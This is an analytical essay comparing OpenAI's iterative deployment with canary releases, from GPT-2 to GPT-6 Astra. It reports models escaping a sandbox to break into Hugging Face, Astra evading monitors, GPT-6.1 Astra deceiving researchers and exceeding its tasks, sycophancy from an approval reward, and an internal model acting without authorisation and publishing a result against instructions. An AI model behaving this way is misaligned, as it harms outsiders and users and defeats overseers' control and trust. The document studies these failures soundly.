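# OpenAI's Iterative Deployment as a Form of Staged Software Rollout

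## What is a staged rollout, and why does OpenAI say it releases AI this way?

Iterative deployment is the policy under which OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, releases successively stronger AI systems to the public and uses what it learns from each release to prepare the next. OpenAI still follows the policy, which grew out of a 2019 dispute over GPT-2, an early text-generating model. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company gave its new model GPT-6 Astra to businesses first in September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the policy was controversial at first but had been "one of our best decisions ever" and had become the industry standard.

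Software engineers have a similar practice called a staged rollout, in which they release a change to larger and larger groups of users and decide at each step whether to continue or stop. It is simpler than OpenAI's version, and engineers have defined its terms and worked out some of the arithmetic.

### How a canary release works

A canary release is a staged rollout with a comparison built in. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change to a service, together with an evaluation that helps engineers decide whether to proceed. The part of the service that receives the change is called the canary, and the part still on the old version serves as the control group. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground. The birds are smaller than people and breathe faster, so gas overcomes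 them sooner.

Testing before release misses some defects, because a test environment never matches the live service exactly and tests do not cover everything users will do. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's engineers installed a new telemetry service, which collects data on how systems are running. It worked as expected on a test cluster of servers, and the next afternoon they applied it to every live cluster in about half an hour. This caused an outage that began affecting customers before the engineers had finished, and the last cluster recovered more than four hours later. In its report on the outage, OpenAI promised phased rollouts with better monitoring for all infrastructure changes, so that any later failure would have limited impact.

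Google lists three requirements for a canary process: a way to send the change to only a subset of the service, a way to evaluate whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that incorporates that evaluation. A team could easily meet the first two and neglect the third. If it measures the canary carefully but widens the release on a fixed date regardless of the results, it has no gate, meaning a test or decision that a release must pass before its next stage.

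The arithmetic is short. Suppose a faulty new version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If engineers send it everywhere, a fifth of all requests fail. If they send it 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

On a service that handles a million requests an hour, that means 10,000 failures an hour instead of 200,000. Google's engineers assume that detection and rollback (returning users to the earlier version) take about as long either way, so the harm is proportional to the share of traffic exposed to the defect.

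The same dilution makes the defect harder to see. An overall failure rate of 1% can pass for background noise, so engineers have to measure the two groups separately to see the contrast between 20% in the canary and very little in the control group. If the gap is too wide, they pause the release and roll it back. Comparing this week's new version with last week's old one is a weaker test, because usage changes over time even when the code doesn't, as it does between a weekend and a Monday.

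Google's engineers suggest starting with a small canary and watching for obvious problems such as crashes, then enlarging it as confidence grows. The more varied the requests, the more traffic the test needs, because a handful of queries reveals little about a service that people use in many different ways. A general-purpose language model therefore needs a relatively large test, since its users may ask it for almost anything.

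In a footnote that is important for AI, Google's engineers say their calculation covers only availability and excludes incidents such as data leaks. A failed request affects the user who made it, and the failures stop when the engineers roll back the release, but a rollback can't undo a leak. Likewise, someone who has learned from an AI model how to carry out an attack keeps that knowledge after the developer withdraws the model, and one such person among the first 5% of users may be enough. A small first stage makes such harms less likely but doesn't limit how severe they are.

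### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's general statements about iterative deployment do not mention canary releases, so the comparison between the two is an analytical one. OpenAI does use ordinary rollout methods when it updates an existing model. It has described trying a version of GPT-4o on a small number of users in an A/B test, which runs two versions side by side on separate groups, and later rolling the update back. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model that only OpenAI's staff were using, comes closest to the comparison because it describes the logic of a canary release without using the term. In it, OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and that developers should therefore combine testing with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back, then use what they learn to improve tests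 and safeguards before expanding access.

Much of this logic was already in place in March 2022, when eight members of staff published OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Since June 2020 the company had offered its models, among them the language model GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, through an API, an interface through which outside developers use a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. The staff listed five strategies:

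- risk analysis before release, using safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave;
- a small initial user base (GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a line of models with extra training to follow instructions, both began as private betas);
- pilots of new uses, for example work with a few customers on when the company could safely allow long-form writing;
- processes for keeping watch on usage, such as reviews of what customers were building and caps on how much and how fast they could use a model;
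- detailed retrospective reviews of safety incidents and major releases.

OpenAI's private betas and pilots meet Google's requirement for a subset, and its monitoring and reviews are a kind of evaluation. That evaluation is tied more loosely to the release decision. OpenAI's staff said they wanted to learn at small scale and apply the lessons before larger launches, and they reported ending the API's waiting list once they had more confidence in their ability to detect and respond to misuse. They did not say what level of misuse would have kept the list in place. They also did not describe a control group, and it is hard to see what one would be for a new kind of product. A canary normally does the same job as the version it replaces, but people want a stronger model because it can do things the old one could not.

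The staff noted that some models benefit more than others from study before release, and said they were not recommending the same approach for every developer or every possible AI system.

Altman made a much larger argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023. The essay defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Altman worried that the world might encounter such a system without any practice. He argued that deploying less powerful versions first would let developers and society keep learning, and so minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

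Altman argued that a gradual transition gives citizens, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulation. It also lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes planning in a vacuum very difficult, so he preferred a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration. He also thought that a slower takeoff, meaning a slower passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, would be easier to make safe. If the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for instance by speeding up an unsafe race between developers, he said OpenAI would significantly change its plans.

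Altman acknowledged a difficulty with this argument. Even if the transition began slowly, he expected its final stages to happen "pretty quickly", and people would have the most to adapt to in those stages.

### Why the policy needs continuous progress

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states the premise behind this approach most clearly. It contrasts two views of how AGI might arrive.

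In the discontinuous view of AI development, systems solve toy problems until, at some moment, one of them can change the world. Earlier systems give developers no real experience of that moment, so all developers can do is practice for it, by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI says it took this approach when it initially withheld GPT-2.

OpenAI now holds a continuous view of AI progress, in which the first AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The company concluded that in such a world, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

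The policy depends on progress being continuous. If each system differs only modestly from the last, a fault in today's model will probably reappear in some form in the next one, after developers have had practice dealing with it, and the worst harm a fault can do grows only a little with each release. If capabilities jump instead, developers can learn little from the weaker system about how the stronger one will fail, and its first release exposes people to harms that nobody has practiced handling. Developers would then face Altman's "one shot" again, however many careful releases came before. OpenAI compared the launch of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people in the field who expected a sudden jump saw a setback for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

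Small steps in capability are probably not enough on their own, because lessons from one model must also apply to the next. OpenAI concedes that what it has learned from older models, or from models trained differently, is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A new training method might add little to a model's measured ability and still change how it fails.

A more recent account from OpenAI's chief scientist makes the premise look less secure. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He expected that, if AI development continues on its current path, the next few years would bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. A very large change over several years can still reach the public as a series of modest releases,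 so this is not a prediction of discontinuity. But a developer that cannot reliably predict the result of a training run is in a poor position to promise that the next step will be small.

Iterative deployment still allows OpenAI to restrict or withhold a model. The company has said that if a model's risks become unacceptable even given its benefits, it may deploy the model only in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

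### Two claims that can fail separately

OpenAI's 2025 statement gives three purposes for iterative deployment: to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. The third is a reason to release a product at all. The first two rest on different factual claims about what releasing in steps achieves, and each needs its own evidence.

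One reason OpenAI gives is that release reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse the technology, and that the company therefore releases new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people". Google's engineers say something similar about ordinary code. This reason weakens as tests improve, and OpenAI has been working to improve them. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a method that runs a candidate model through realistic conversations to preview its behavior, though the company treats this as a complement to its other checks. A fault that surfaces only after everyone has the model still shows that the tests missed something, but the purpose of a canary release is to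 catch such faults while few people are exposed.

The other claim, that stepwise release gives society time to adapt, has no counterpart in a canary release. Engineers who canary a change generally hope that users won't notice it. Altman (2026) gives the current version of the claim in *Our principles*, writing that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI capability. He adds that stepwise release is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious problems before going further. People are supposed to adapt by becoming familiar with the technology. OpenAI said in 2023 that people who had used its tools joined the debate about them more effectively than they would have without firsthand experience.

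This claim depends more on how quickly releases come than on how large each one is. Ten modest releases in one year would be continuous but would leave a legislature very little time to respond. In a document on AI progress and policy, OpenAI described two schools of thought. The first holds that AI will progress like the printing press or the internet and that people will have a chance to adapt. The second is concerned with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

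The two claims also conflict over how many people should get a new model. A developer looking for faults wants the smallest group that is still representative. Adaptation needs wide exposure, because a society cannot get used to something that only a few hundred testers have seen. The release of GPT-6 Astra was a compromise that Google's engineers have no reason to consider. Semafor reported that businesses received the model first so that they could address their security vulnerabilities, so the early release served more to give defenders a head start than to find faults in the model.

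## How has OpenAI staged its releases since 2019?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to businesses before the public, but it has not always staged releases by type of customer. It released small versions of GPT-2 before large ones, and it opened ChatGPT to the public on the first day. Until 2026, OpenAI alone decided when to widen access. Of the systems below, it released only GPT-2 for download. It offered the others as online services, so it could cut off users after a release.

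| Release | What OpenAI staged | First stage | Who controlled the next stage | Could OpenAI withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Size of the model | Smallest version, for anyone | OpenAI, after finding little misuse | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Users and uses | Private beta | OpenAI, once more confident of handling misuse | Yes |
| DALL·E 2 (2022) | Users | 200 people | OpenAI, once more confident in its safety system | Yes |
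| ChatGPT (2022) | Nothing | The public | No later stage | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | Users | A small group of partners | OpenAI, with the US government's approval | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Users, and what the model would do for them | Selected organizations | OpenAI, under its own safety rules | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October 2026) | Nothing | Internal tests only | OpenAI, which canceled the launch | Nothing to withdraw |

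### GPT-2: one size at a time

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. In February 2019 it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). A version with 355 million followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out nine months after the first.

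OpenAI released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions, the last about twelve times the size of the first, and anyone could download each one. A canary release instead expands the group of users at each stage. OpenAI reasoned that larger models write more coherently and so are more open to misuse, and that it could study a smaller version before deciding whether to release the next.

Between stages, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They also gave four outside research groups early access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. A team at Cornell University studied how easily machine-generated disinformation deceives people, and a center at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. In May OpenAI published sample text from all four sizes, including the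 two it was still withholding, so that others could train people and software to recognize such text.

OpenAI's staff found people discussing misuse, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and there was no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. This was reasonable evidence about amateurs but much weaker evidence about state-sponsored groups, which, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged, have the most resources and are the hardest to observe.

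Withholding the largest version of GPT-2 was also becoming less effective. Students at two universities had replicated GPT-2 independently, and one group had published a similar model. Since OpenAI had already described its method, holding back the largest version could only delay a capable attacker. OpenAI also could not reverse any of the four releases, because people who had downloaded the weights could keep and copy them.

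Six years later, OpenAI and its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, disagreed about the reasoning behind the GPT-2 release. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to the discontinuous view of AI progress and called it "outsized caution". Brundage, who had helped plan the release, replied that it was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. He pointed out that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that no part of the plan had rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

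The 2019 report, which Brundage co-wrote, supports him on the method. In it, OpenAI's staff described using findings from smaller models to guide decisions about larger ones, and hoped that the delay had given the public time to adapt. OpenAI now makes the same two claims for iterative deployment. The dangers they listed, such as fake news and impersonation, also don't depend on any theory about how AGI will arrive.

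It is harder to tell whether the caution was excessive. Some researchers said at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The low level of misuse fits their view, but it also fits the view that the delay helped. Brundage was more worried about the future, because he thought OpenAI's new account would create a burden of proof under which staff needed "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could hold a model back.

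### GPT-3 and DALL·E 2: one group of users at a time

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, through its API without publishing the weights. When it announced the API, the company said that it needed revenue to pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that an API would make it easier to respond to misuse.

OpenAI can control misuse more easily when a model runs on its own computers. Someone who holds the weights can run the model unobserved, strip out its safeguards and pass it on. API customers hold no copy and must send every request through OpenAI, which can filter requests, limit how many each customer sends, and close a spammer's account without interrupting anyone else. OpenAI said it could not predict all the uses of its models, and argued that broadening access gradually was safer than publishing a model whose access it could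 never adjust. Altman relied on the same distinction in July 2025, when he delayed a model that OpenAI intended people to download. The Hans India, in *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*, quoted him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back."

During GPT-3's private beta, OpenAI gradually expanded both who could use the model and what they could use it for, so a developer with access could still be waiting for permission to launch a product. OpenAI kept a waiting list for access for almost a year and a half, until late 2021.

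OpenAI expanded access to DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, much faster. In April 2022 it opened the system to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users as what it called a research preview, an early release meant to gather feedback. In *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, Jang (2022) announced on May 18 that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list and hoped to raise that rate as it learned more and gained confidence in its safety system.

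The rate then rose enormously. On July 20 OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from the waiting list "over the coming weeks". At 1,000 a week, that would have taken

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

At the announced rate, OpenAI could have admitted at most 9,000 people in the nine weeks since the May announcement. The new invitation was for more than a hundred times that number. If one user in 100,000 would find a seriously harmful use for the system, OpenAI would most likely have seen no such person among its first 9,000 users, but could expect about ten among the next million.

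Before the beta, OpenAI made its content filters more accurate and blocked uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. It credited these changes to what it had learned from the preview. But it published no target that the safety system had to reach before the million invitations went out, so the decision to expand rested on the company's own confidence.

OpenAI removed the waiting list on September 28, when more than 1.5 million people were using DALL·E to make over 2 million images a day. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI said that scaling up responsibly had "required an iterative deployment approach". The post's timeline dates the earlier steps about a month before OpenAI announced them. Throughout the rollout, OpenAI could close the accounts of users who broke its rules, and did so during the preview.

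### ChatGPT: open on the first day

OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, on November 30, 2022. OpenAI (2022) again used the term "research preview" in its announcement, but this time there was no waiting list, and the public could try the chatbot immediately for free.

OpenAI's staff badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. Willison (2023), a programmer, excerpted on his blog a press account in which an employee described a betting pool on how many users it would have in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. According to the same account, the launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realize it had happened.

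Public demand determined the size of ChatGPT's first stage, unlike in a canary release, where engineers choose how many users get the new version first. The number of users was ten times the highest guess inside the company. OpenAI could still change the model or take it offline, as it later did with an update to GPT-4o, but it had no small first group in which to notice a problem.

OpenAI called ChatGPT's launch the latest step in its iterative deployment, by which it meant a sequence of different models. Experience with GPT-3 and Codex had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards, and experience with ChatGPT would shape those of stronger systems. A developer can learn from one model to the next in this way without staging any single release. In a staged release, a small group tries a model before a larger one gets it. Nolan noticed that OpenAI's 2025 statement endorsed iterative deployment but did not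 mention staged deployment.

### GPT-5.6: a smaller first stage at the government's request

In June 2026, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the strongest of which was Sol. Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked the company to release the model at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios relied on a single unnamed source and described the request as the first of its kind before a launch.

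The next day, June 26, OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It described the participants as trusted partners whose names it had "shared with the government". The Stack, a technology news site, cited a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. OpenAI was also offering the models to selected organizations through its own API and its coding tool, Codex.

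Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, which cited The Information. That would give officials a veto over each customer, whereas sharing a list of names could mean only that OpenAI kept them informed. A recent executive order had asked AI companies to submit new models for government review voluntarily, so OpenAI may have been free to refuse.

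The way the preview ended supports the stronger reading, that in practice the government shared control over the release with OpenAI, whatever the formal position was. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began the public release on July 9, 13 days after the preview started, once the administration had approved it. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials.

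What the model had to do to pass is less clear. OpenAI said it was still working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", so there was apparently no settled procedure in June. OpenAI assessed Sol as below its highest risk level for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

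OpenAI had its own reasons for a phased release. It said that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model, and it wanted to learn whether the new safeguards would interfere with legitimate work. But it objected to government control of access as a long-term default, arguing that this kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems.

### GPT-6 Astra: limits on users and on tasks

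The next release depended more on OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, a published set of rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards a release needs. In August 2026, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. In response, it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

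On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. In one set of tests with requests designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks, leaving the rest for other safeguards to catch, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

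Staff had been using the model for weeks before the launch. OpenAI now treats internal use as a stage with its own check. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model stays within its instructions and can block it from internal use. The company had reason for this check because in July, OpenAI models undergoing tests had escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has it.

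The public rollout began on September 3. The first recipients were a limited set of organizations in an OpenAI program called Daybreak Access, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model would reach all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers "over the coming days", along with developers using its API and two outside cloud services. The post did not include free accounts in the rollout. About a week later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page for business customers listed the model as available in the company's work and coding products and in the API. For Enterprise customers, it was off until their administrators enabled it.

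OpenAI announced the second stage on the day it began the first, and its launch post named no result from the first organizations that would stop the second stage. The rollout was closer to a schedule than to a process in which each stage depends on the results of the last, although OpenAI could still have halted it. A few days was also a short head start for businesses that needed to find and fix flaws in their software.

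OpenAI separately limited what the model would do, and this limit lasted longer. Ordinary users could ask Astra to review code for security problems and write fixes, but it would refuse to build a working demonstration of an attack. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for more advanced security work and planned to extend this access to other defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. As long as the refusals held up, OpenAI could give the model to many people while restricting its most dangerous abilities to a much smaller group.

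Astra passed OpenAI's gate even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Safety overview* reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI called for more research but released the model anyway, citing other tests in which Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol. The company made the decision by weighing the results together, under rules it had written itself.

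### GPT-6.1: one model canceled, another released

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI told CTV News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026).

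OpenAI found the faults before the first public stage and held the model back, at some commercial cost. This was not a rollback, because no customer had the model. It is the clearest case among these releases of a test result stopping a launch, and nothing in these reports suggests that the government required it.

On September 29, the day news of the cancellation broke, OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model in the same line that it said came close to GPT-6 Astra on difficult work. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), the model went to the API and gradually to users of ChatGPT's work features and Codex, first to Pro subscribers and then to those on the Plus, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI gives no safety reason for that order in the notes, and a company short of computing capacity might well choose the same one.

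## Do these releases catch faults as a canary release does?

OpenAI's releases have repeatedly revealed faults that its tests missed, which supports the first of its two claims. OpenAI has been less successful at finding these faults while few people have the new version. In its best-known failure, a faulty update passed a small test and then went to every ChatGPT user.

### GPT-3: misuse of an unexpected kind

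When OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it worried most about influence operations, which are organized campaigns to sway public opinion with misleading content. It designed its early usage rules and detection systems around such risks. In its 2022 review, OpenAI reported that it had since stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI hadn't anticipated some of this misuse and had underestimated how common other kinds would be.

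Real use also showed that one safeguard had the wrong target. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading texts by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot with longer outputs showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI's staff came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. They would not have learned this by testing how well GPT-3 wrote long articles.

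The staff also found that academic benchmarks often didn't reflect the misuse they were seeing. Some covered only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions even though customers were using the model to write. OpenAI responded by building its own classifiers, which sort text into categories such as hate speech or harassment, and improved later models by using them to filter the training data.

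The figure of "hundreds" includes only the misuse that OpenAI caught. The company didn't say how many customers it had checked, and its staff asked in the same review what kinds of incidents they might still be missing. GPT-3's release is therefore good evidence that releasing a model reveals unexpected kinds of misuse, but weak evidence of how much misuse there was.

### DALL·E 2: a low rate of confirmed violations

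OpenAI did publish a rate for DALL·E 2. In May 2022, about a month into the preview, Jang reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. The confirmed rate was therefore below about

0.0005 × 0.30 = 0.00015, or 150 images in a million.

Users had made just over 3 million images by then. Even if they had downloaded or shared all of them, reviewers would have confirmed only about 450 violations.

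The rate leaves out violations that OpenAI's system failed to flag, images that users made but neither downloaded nor shared, and harms that the content policy didn't cover. The policy didn't cover the biases DALL·E 2 had picked up from its training data, for example. OpenAI was handling those separately, by asking users to report problem images and not to share realistic images that included faces.

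The preview users were also unusual, because OpenAI had chosen people it trusted and they knew it was watching how they used the system. A low rate in this group was a reason to admit more people, but a weak basis for predicting what a million strangers would do. Even a constant rate produces many more violations as use grows. By late September users were making over 2 million images a day, and at 150 per million that could mean up to 300 confirmed violations daily.

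### GPT-4o: a small test that approved a faulty update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the closest of OpenAI's public releases to an ordinary canary release, because the company tried the new version on a small number of users and compared it with the old one. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

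OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday, April 25. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday, April 28, they began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

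The rollout took about a day, but staff were not sure of the fault until Sunday, when everyone already had the update. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Limiting the update to 5% of users until Monday would have exposed far fewer people, provided staff could still have recognized the problem in the smaller group.

The small test before the rollout should have caught the fault, but its results were favorable. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training for this update had added a reward based on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, so a more flattering model could get good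 results without being better for its users.

OpenAI's other checks didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favorable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

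Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that managers approved it because users in the test came back more often. In both accounts, people inside OpenAI had doubts before the full release, but the company gave more weight to the test results.

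Public use had also produced earlier evidence of a problem, but in a form that OpenAI didn't count in its release tests. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's reprint of the Times investigation, reports that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

The March emails concerned a version older than the April update, and The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. A canary release is poor at finding a fault that the older version shares. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) explains that Google's automated system for judging canaries tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control group, without trying to establish whether either is healthy. If both versions flatter users,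 the comparison shows little difference. A series of updates could also pass every comparison even if each was slightly worse than the last. Google therefore advises engineers to check the service against fixed standards as well.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavior problems block a release even when user tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These improvements came from what it learned from the release. OpenAI argued, fairly, that its evaluations would never catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone, but it could have written a test for sycophancy before this update.

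### A long-running model used only by OpenAI's staff

In July 2026 OpenAI described a more successful case. It had given some of its staff monitored access to an experimental model that could work on a problem for very long periods without help. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. This one often kept trying, and it sometimes took actions that its users had not authorized and that OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted.

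OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that its models became worse at this as a task went on. A new monitoring system reviewed each task as a whole, since a series of actions can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable. The system could stop the model and alert the user.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring access, the company reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

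This is the closest match to a canary release in OpenAI's record. The first group was small, staff were watching for trouble, and the results determined whether the model went further. The account is OpenAI's own and omits the number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell how much the fixes improved the model's behavior. It is also evidence for limited internal use rather than public release. A critic could reasonably ask why OpenAI needs the public to find such faults if its own staff can find them first.

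### How many uses does it take to see a rare harm?

Some harms are too rare for a small group to reveal. Suppose that each use of a model has the same small probability *p* of causing a certain harm, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance that a single use is harmless is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* uses are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, that figure has to fall to 5%:

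(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *p* is small the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. The number of uses needed is therefore about 3/*p*.

If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, OpenAI would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if a test of that size found no sign of the harm, the rate could still be about one in 100,000. At that rate, the harm would occur about 1,000 times a day if the service handled 100 million conversations a day.

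In practice a developer needs more than 3/*p* uses. Someone or something has to recognize the harm, and a conversation that slowly deepens a delusion may go unnoticed. One case also doesn't show that the new version caused the harm. People in distress use the old version too, so the developer needs enough cases among users of each version to compare the two groups.

The GPT-4o test missed the model's sycophancy, though it probably included enough users to reveal it. The problem was common enough to become clear within days of the full rollout, so a small group should have shown it if OpenAI had been measuring it.

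The calculation also assumes that early users are typical, but OpenAI often invites trusted users first, and they are unlikely to include people who plan to misuse the model. Even a random sample can hide harm to a small group. If one user in 1,000 is especially vulnerable, a test with 10,000 users will include about ten such people, and their bad experiences will barely change the average rating.

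Some harms also take time to develop. Google's engineers advise running a canary for at least one complete unit of work, which for an ordinary web request takes a few seconds. For someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support, the relevant unit may be weeks or months of conversation. OpenAI admitted that in the GPT-4o update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

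### What a rollback can't do

A rollback cannot undo some harms, such as data leaks. In one mild case, staff told OpenAI's long-running model to share a research result only inside the company, but it also posted the result publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was a harmless way to train small models faster, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either.

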